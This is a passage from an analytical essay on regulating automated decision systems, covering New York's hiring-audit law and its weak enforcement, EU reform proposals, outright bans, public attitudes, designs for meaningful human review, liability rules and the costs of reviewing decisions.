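The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, unless someone sues under other laws.

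In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers in the law's first months and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fall outside it. The rate of compliance with the audit rule could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100 per cent, if only those 18 did. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

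Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 40 per cent to a manager's rating and 20 per cent to experience can argue that it needs no audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 50 per cent. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is not covered. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition, according to research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

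Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many of the audits also had weaknesses, such as artificial test data or missing data on applicants' sex or ethnicity.

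Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, so the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. It also selects 80 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex, and the published ratio excludes them. If they are 100 men, of whom it selects 60, and 100 women, of whom it selects 20, the true ratio is 0.74, and the published ratio looks acceptable only because of the exclusion.

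Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit prompted by a published audit could cost far more. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have fixed the tool, stopped using it or chosen not to publish the audit.

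The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a bias-audit firm, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

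The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. The first point is weak, because a regulator that receives few complaints and misses most faults would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

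New York's law therefore has several separate problems, and more staff would not solve all of them.

| Problem | Evidence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | At least 17 potential breaches at 32 companies | Fines large enough to matter |
| Loophole | Employers judge for themselves whether a score carries enough weight | A definition based on what the software does |
| Weak enforcement | Misrouted calls, superficial reviews, little use of the city's own technical experts | Trained staff and routine checks |
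| No standard to meet | An employer may keep using a tool after a bad result | A minimum ratio, or a duty to fix or justify the disparity |

Enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and in September 2026 the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department's record settlement that month, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

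Other states have not copied New York's audit requirement, which makes employers measure bias but does not limit it. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead (*States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, National Law Review, 2026). Illinois has since January 2026 banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but does not make them test for it. A law that both required testing and banned discriminatory effects would be much easier to enforce.

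### Wider assessments and regulators who can audit

Popescu Ljungholm proposes three reforms to EU law that address similar weaknesses. The first would extend the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment to all high-risk commercial uses and require a standard method, independent verification and public results. The current duty does not cover most private employers, so the extension would matter most for recruitment, dismissal and work arranged through apps.

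Popescu Ljungholm expects companies to object to the cost, and replies that medicines and financial products also need a risk assessment before sale. The comparison fits small employers less well, because a drug company tests one product for millions of patients, while a shop with 30 employees might have to assess software it uses twice a year. Popescu Ljungholm would allow lighter procedures for small firms. Alternatively, the provider could carry out the common tests once, and each employer would assess only how its own staff will use the results.

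The second reform would define effective oversight. Reviewers would need access to the underlying data and protection from punishment for overriding the software, and they would have to record the substance of each review as well as its outcome. This definition would help a public body judge a proposal in advance, because an agency that cannot promise these conditions has no plausible plan for oversight.

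The third reform is to give regulators the staff, money and independence to examine systems themselves. Popescu Ljungholm cites a 2019 study that found no case in which a European data protection authority had audited a complex machine-learning system and then imposed a penalty under Article 22. Many systems will fall under both a data protection authority and a new AI regulator, and each may examine only part of the problem. Popescu Ljungholm therefore wants the law to require the two to cooperate, with one authority leading each task.

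This is probably the most urgent of the three. Britain's visa tool was still in use in May 2018, when European law began to require a data protection assessment for high-risk processing. The Home Office promised such an assessment only when it withdrew the tool in 2020. A broader duty to assess would have made no difference there unless somebody had checked that the assessment had been done.

Regulators cannot inspect every system and do not need to. If an authority audits a random 5 per cent of registered systems each year, an organisation with 20 of them can expect about one audit a year. Because it would not know which system the authority would pick, it would have a reason to keep all 20 assessments honest.

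### Outright bans

Green's red lines are the strictest form of advance decision, because no test result can override them. He supports bans on police use of facial recognition, which several American jurisdictions have adopted. He argues that a more accurate surveillance system would be more oppressive, so improving it would not answer the objection. The AI Act also bans some systems outright, such as those that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Popescu Ljungholm points out that these bans leave no room for weighing benefits against harms.

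Illinois banned some uses of AI in mental health care in August 2025. Its law on psychological services forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for some record-keeping. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to patients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

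A ban like this is easy to understand and does not depend on a human reviewer staying alert. A regulator that finds an app advertising an AI therapist does not have to measure the app's error rate or work out how carefully it was supervised. The ban also does not rely on users to appeal against bad advice, which a person in crisis has little chance to notice or challenge.

When approval is delayed or refused, people who could have benefited from a system go without it. In a trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a therapy chatbot or waited for access to it. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result does not show that an unsupervised app is safe. But someone who cannot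 find or afford a therapist may get no treatment without the chatbot.

The ban may also block products designed and tested for depression and push people towards worse ones that were not. The law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, even if users confide in it every night.

The right kind of ban therefore depends on why a legislature objects to a system. A permanent ban makes sense if the use would be wrong even with a system that worked perfectly. The worry about AI therapy is mostly that it may harm patients, which trials can test. A ban that lapses for any product that passes an independent trial would protect patients in the meantime and give companies a reason to pay for the trial.

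Bans also need a definition that covers successor systems. A court in The Hague ended SyRI, but its ruling covered only one law, so ministers could still write another. The Dutch government then developed similar systems on other legal grounds, according to research that Popescu Ljungholm cites.

### What the public would approve

Green's second stage assumes that the public, or its representatives, will ask for better safeguards. Surveys suggest that people want them. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute questioned 3,513 people in Britain for a report published in March 2025. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation and 65 per cent chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious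 harm.

These questions did not mention any drawbacks. Almost anyone would like a right of appeal with no drawbacks, and the answers might differ if the question added that every claim would take two weeks longer. The questions also did not specify when regulators should act, since regulators can have the power to stop a dangerous product even if companies are allowed to launch it first.

Many people accept some uses of AI in government. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 70 per cent said that AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. The office could not fairly cite this result in support of automatic suspensions based on the city's fraud score, because "at least a small role" covers both choosing files for an official to read and cutting off a family's rent money. The question was also about searching for fraud, not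 deciding whether someone committed it.

Citizens' juries can examine such differences because their members hear evidence and discuss it before they answer. In 2019, researchers ran two juries in Coventry and Manchester with 36 members in total. The jurors compared AI systems that could not explain their results with less accurate ones that could. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy for recruitment and for deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme.

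The jurors sensibly distinguished between stroke diagnosis and recruitment. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be right, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. A single rule for all sensitive decisions would ignore that difference. However, two juries cannot represent a whole country, and the organisers' choice of experts and examples may have influenced them.

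A jury could also make Green's public stage harder to capture. Few benefit claimants will attend a weekday council meeting to face a vendor's sales team. A city could instead draw 20 residents by lot, including people who have claimed benefits, pay them for their time and let them question both the office and an independent expert. They could consider how many innocent families the office should be allowed to investigate for each fraud it finds, a question that can't be answered from the score's accuracy alone. The council would still vote, but if it departed from the jury's answer, it would have to explain why in public.

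## Proposals for human review that can change the outcome

A council that approves a fraud score on condition that an official reads every flagged file still has to decide what the office must give that official. Most proposals for better review address a lack of time, authority or attention. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess themselves, covers all three. The EDPS does not offer it as a test of legal compliance. It also warns that review cannot make up for a bad system, and that an organisation should not yet use software that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

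### Time to read the file

The checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes minimum "review budgets" for safety-critical decisions. It recommends that organisations stop claiming that a human is in the loop and instead test whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

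Suppose a benefits office allows an average of 15 minutes per claim. An official who reviews for six hours a day could then handle 24 claims, compared with 1,080 at 20 seconds each. Officials could still spend longer on difficult claims, because the 15 minutes is an average.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest monitoring the mean review time, but the mean is easy to manipulate. If an official has six hours to review 24 claims, confirms 23 of them in 20 seconds each and leaves the last one open on the screen for the rest of the time, the mean is still 15 minutes. The median would be 20 seconds, so an office should publish both.

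The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mostly indirect. Polish job advisers had about four minutes per interview and changed almost nothing, but they also had other reasons for making so few changes. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias. Neither finding shows how long an official needs to review a benefits claim. An office could find out by giving randomly chosen groups of officials 5, 15 or 30 minutes to review the same test files. If the 30-minute group caught hardly any more errors than the 15-minute group, the extra time would not be worth paying for.

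A caseload limit also creates a queue when demand rises. An office with enough staff for 10,000 claims a month will fall 2,000 further behind each month if it receives 12,000. The rule therefore has to specify whether payments continue while people wait. If they continue until an official has reviewed the claim, the office, rather than the family, bears the cost of the delay and has a reason to hire more staff.

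### Authority to overrule the software

Under the checklist, a reviewer's job description should state that the reviewer may override the system. Reviewers should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An official who finds that the software has merged two people's records in three files could then stop it before it did the same to hundreds more. A senior colleague would have to decide quickly whether to restart it, because a mistaken halt could hold up thousands of payments.

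The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find jobs through apps, puts some of these proposals into law. It requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

Such protection would have helped the Polish advisers who feared repercussions from their supervisors. But it should not cover every override, since most of the American bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An employer needs to be able to retrain or move a reviewer if independent checks show that most of that person's overrides were wrong, but it should not be able to punish someone merely for disagreeing often. That limit will be hard to enforce, because a manager can give a frequent dissenter duller work without mentioning the overrides.

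Rules on written reasons can also discourage officials from disagreeing with the software. Poland required a justification only when an adviser changed a result. If a justification takes three minutes, an official who accepts the software's result on all 24 of a day's claims saves three minutes on each. Requiring reasons for acceptances too removes this incentive, but would take 72 minutes of a six-hour review day.

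Writing one sentence that cites evidence from the file would take less time. "The landlord's letter of 3 March confirms the second address" suggests that the official read the file, while "high risk score" suggests that they did not. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers write such justifications in their own words. Auditors would still have to compare some of them with the files, since a language model can produce a plausible reason in seconds.

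Recording reasons for agreeing would also help to interpret rates of agreement. According to an audit cited by the EDPS, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If officers gave reasons only in the other 5 per cent, the record would not show why they usually agreed.

### Planted errors and second readers

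To keep baggage screeners alert when real threats are rare, airports use software called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The checklist recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, as long as the tests neither affect the public nor impair the reviewers' work. Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

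Suppose an office with 20 reviewers plants 200 wrong recommendations a month among its 10,000 real ones. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each adds 50 hours of work, or 2 per cent. If the reviewers catch 100 of them, the office's true detection rate is probably between 43 and 57 per cent. But each reviewer sees only about ten planted errors a month, and someone who catches five could have a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent. The office can therefore judge its working conditions every month, but it needs about a year of results to judge an individual reviewer.

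Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations decide in advance which failures will make them withdraw a system. The council could, for example, require the office to suspend the fraud score if reviewers catch fewer than 60 per cent of planted errors for two months in a row.

The method may work less well in an office than at an airport, because a weapon is visible in the X-ray image, while an official's screen may not show that the software missed a letter. Reviewers could also become good at spotting only the kinds of error that testers tend to plant. The best test files would probably come from real mistakes that people exposed through appeals, with personal details changed.

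Another remedy is to add a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither sees the other's decision and so neither can influence the other. The checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, which would include stopping a benefit.

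The benefit of a second reader depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each catches half of the wrong recommendations and reverses 1 per cent of the correct ones. If one objection is enough to change the result, they catch 75 per cent of the wrong recommendations but reverse about 2 per cent of the correct ones. If both must object, they catch 25 per cent and reverse almost no correct ones. These figures assume that the readers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same misleading summary. A second reader also doubles the cost, and the office needs someone to settle disagreements.

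### Overseers who are overseen themselves

Reviewers can be biased, mistaken or too loyal to their employer, so the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes a design he calls "institutionalised distrust". Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts intervene because they do not assume that people in power are honest and competent. People can trust the institutions more as a result. The EDPS lists the six principles Laux derives from this idea. The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

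| Laux's principle | What it could mean for the fraud score |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office publishes its reasons for using the score and what it expects to achieve |
| Periodic mandates | The auditors who check the reviewers serve fixed terms, so they have less time to grow close to the office |
| Collective decisions | A panel, not one manager, decides whether the score stays in use |
| Limited competence | The panel can suspend the score but has no say over who deserves benefits |
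| Accountability in law | Families can challenge the office in court |
| Transparency | The office publishes its reviewers' test results and says whether they use AI themselves |

Laux's principles avoid the need for an endless chain of overseers because courts, fixed terms and publicity also constrain the people at the top. But following them is expensive for a small town, which might have to share a panel with its neighbours. The EDPS notes that a panel reduces individual bias without guaranteeing competence.

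In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe how the people involved could divide the work of oversight, which they judge by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An official who corrects one claim provides real-time oversight. Someone responsible for systemic oversight notices that officials have corrected the same mistake 40 times and gets the software changed. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

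In Robodebt, nobody used the tribunal's corrections to end the income averaging. The department needed someone with a duty to look for patterns in those corrections and the power to stop the scheme.

### Challenges from the people affected

A right to contest a decision lets the people affected point out mistakes that a reviewer has missed. They may know at once that an address or a payslip is wrong. But the right helps only people who use it, and most of the American nursing facility denials went unchallenged.

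Tribunals and ombudsmen add independence, and an ombudsman can look for a pattern that no single complainant could prove. Their findings would help more people if an office had to search its other files for the same fault and reopen the affected ones without waiting for more appeals. This search often takes little work when software caused the error. Because one tribunal member may be wrong about the law, officials who disagree with a finding should have to appeal to a higher court rather than compensate one person and carry on as before.

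The Platform Work Directive contains some of the most detailed rights to challenge decisions. If a delivery app's software recommends suspending a courier's account, a human must make the decision. The platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The courier, or a representative, can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. Breaches of the rules on algorithms can bring fines as high as the GDPR's maximum.

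The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. A platform must correct a decision that infringes the courier's rights within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. If it suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March but the reply is not due until 24 March. The review rules also do not require the platform to restore the account in the meantime, and they do not bar the manager who made the decision from answering the request.

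Few couriers can use these rights yet. EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of it. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin must still rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and German employment law.

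The European Commission can take late countries to court. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower protection rules late. Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. But on the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

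### What liability law reaches

Liability could give organisations a financial reason to provide good review. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm involving AI. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). National law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

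The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI and cloud services, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. This is an improvement for patients injured by defective diagnostic software.

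The EU's new Product Liability Directive will do little for a family whose benefit an office has wrongly stopped. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. Lost rent money alone is not on that list. If the family's eviction led to diagnosed depression, they might have a claim, but they would have to link the illness to a defect in the software. Services generally fall outside the directive, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes, so it does not cover an official's careless review of software that worked as intended.

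The withdrawn directive would have left much the same gap. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a person's assessment when AI had only given advice, on the grounds that the victim could trace the harm to that person. Neither directive therefore covers the typical case of failed oversight, in which an official approves a bad recommendation and someone loses money. The family has to use benefit appeals, data protection law or national rules on the liability of public authorities.

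At first, it may be hard to claim compensation even for harm that the new directive covers. In June 2026, Hungary was the only EU country that had adopted the necessary national law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings it under the new ones. Britain is only considering a similar change, and its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027.

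### A pledge that could reveal whether reviewers are any good

Contracts might fill part of the gap. A client who buys AI-assisted audit or legal work cannot see whether the firm's experts would still catch the AI's mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) examines a possible solution, in which the firm pledges to pay a large sum if its work fails. The paper models the largest such pledge that courts will enforce. It does not cover penalties for individual reviewers, or fines.

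A companion paper, *Three Ceilings* (2026), gives the expected cost of a pledge to the firm:

*C* = *θ* × *π* × (1 − *ρ*) × *L*.

Here *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *ρ* is the share of failures that the firm's experts correct, *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a remaining failure, and *L* is the sum pledged. Suppose a failure would cost the client €100,000 and the client could normally prove 80 per cent of failures. But the client checks the work with software that uses the same AI model as the firm and shares some of its blind spots, so it misses 40 per cent of the failures the client could otherwise prove. *θ* is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. For the client to get full compensation on average, *L* must be €100,000/0.48, or about €208,000.

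If the AI fails in 10 per cent of jobs, a firm whose experts correct 80 per cent of the failures can expect to pay €2,000 per job, compared with €8,000 for a firm whose experts correct only 20 per cent. A firm's willingness to make the pledge can therefore indicate that its reviewers are good. But the firm must be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of 2.08 times the client's loss.

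English courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that firms expect courts to enforce, and let *F*(*m*) be the share of cases in which a pledge of that size would work. Let *λ* be how far above the loss, as a multiple of it, courts would go to protect a client's interest in capable reviewers. Experience with the courts then produces a new expectation:

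*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*).

Expectations stop changing when *D*(*m*) = *m*. One solution is always *m* = 1, which means plain compensation, because no pledge works at that level unless every failure can be proved. Bauer's main result is that two more solutions appear when *λ* is above about 1.95. For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3, which puts the other solutions at 1.77 and 4. Expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, while those that start below it fall to 1.

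For example, a multiple of 2 is enough in 46 per cent of cases in Bauer's model, so the next expectation is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. The table continues this calculation, with expectations adjusting fully in each round.

| Round | Firms first expect 2.00 | Firms first expect 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Two markets with the same law and the same technology could end up with very different contracts. A temporary shock could also do lasting damage. In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. If a lack of insurance meant that firms could afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss for long enough, expectations would fall to 1 times the loss and stay there after insurance returned. Bauer concludes that a modest public backstop during the insurance shortage could be worth more than generous cover later.

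The model depends on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in keeping capable reviewers, and one ruling against it could reduce *λ* to zero in the country where it was made. The model also assumes that courts recognise the interest only where pledges would already work. The English value of *λ* comes from one loan dispute, in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the standard one. *Three Ceilings* adds the assumption that nothing the client does affects the chance of failure, which is doubtful if the client supplies the records.

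Firms may also be able to avoid the penalty rule, for example by writing the pledge as a price reduction. Bauer accepts that the cost of such redrafting limits how much harm the rule can do. A proof checker has verified part of the mathematics, including the logic of the lasting collapse, but it cannot verify how judges will behave. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and has published a book that draws on this work, has a commercial interest in the subject.

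Pledges suit businesses that negotiate contracts. A benefits office could demand one from a company that reviews claims on its behalf, but the families making those claims would not be parties to the contract. They would gain only if the prospect of having to pay made the company's reviewers more careful.

### What fifteen minutes per decision costs

If an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and an official spends 15 minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 2,500 hours. If a full-time official has 120 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and breaks, the office needs about 21 officials. At €5,000 a month each, including taxes and pensions, they cost about €104,000 a month, or just over €10 per decision. If the average benefit is €500 a month, each review costs about 2 per cent of one month's benefit.

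The office could save money by reviewing only refusals or a random sample. Suppose the software refuses 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and approves 8,000, 160 of them wrongly. Reviewers again catch half of the errors and reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

| Design | Reviews | Monthly cost | Wrong refusals left | Wrong approvals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | €0 | 200 | 160 |
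| Every decision | 10,000 | €104,000 | 178 | 98 |
| Refusals only | 2,000 | €21,000 | 100 | 178 |
| Random 10 per cent | 1,000 | €10,000 | 198 | 154 |

Reviewing only refusals costs a fifth as much as reviewing everything. It also leaves fewer people wrongly refused, because officials who review approvals turn 78 correct ones into refusals. The office could reduce this harm by requiring a second official to agree before anyone reverses an approval. However, reviewing everything prevents more wrong payments, which matters if the office later reclaims them from families who have already spent the money.

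In other settings, the dangerous error may be a decision to do nothing. A child welfare office that reviewed only high risk scores would miss a child the software had wrongly rated as safe. Each organisation therefore has to work out which mistakes do the most harm before it decides what to review.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions corrects few errors, and the EDPS points out that reviewers usually find them only after the decision has taken effect. The review does not help people outside the sample unless the office uses the findings to fix the system. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and ensuring that the sample represents different groups.

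The sample is more useful for measuring errors, but not if the usual reviewers check it as they normally do. Of the 200 refusals in a 10 per cent sample, 20 would be wrong. If reviewers caught 10 of these and wrongly reversed two correct refusals, they would report an error rate of 6 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. The sample should go to experienced staff who do not see the earlier results.

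The office could combine the two designs by reviewing every refusal for 15 minutes and having experienced staff spend 45 minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen decisions. At the same hourly rate, this would cost about €30,000 a month, less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. Over a year, the sample would contain about 100 decisions that were still wrong after review, which should be enough to show which kinds of claim the software and the reviewers most often get wrong.
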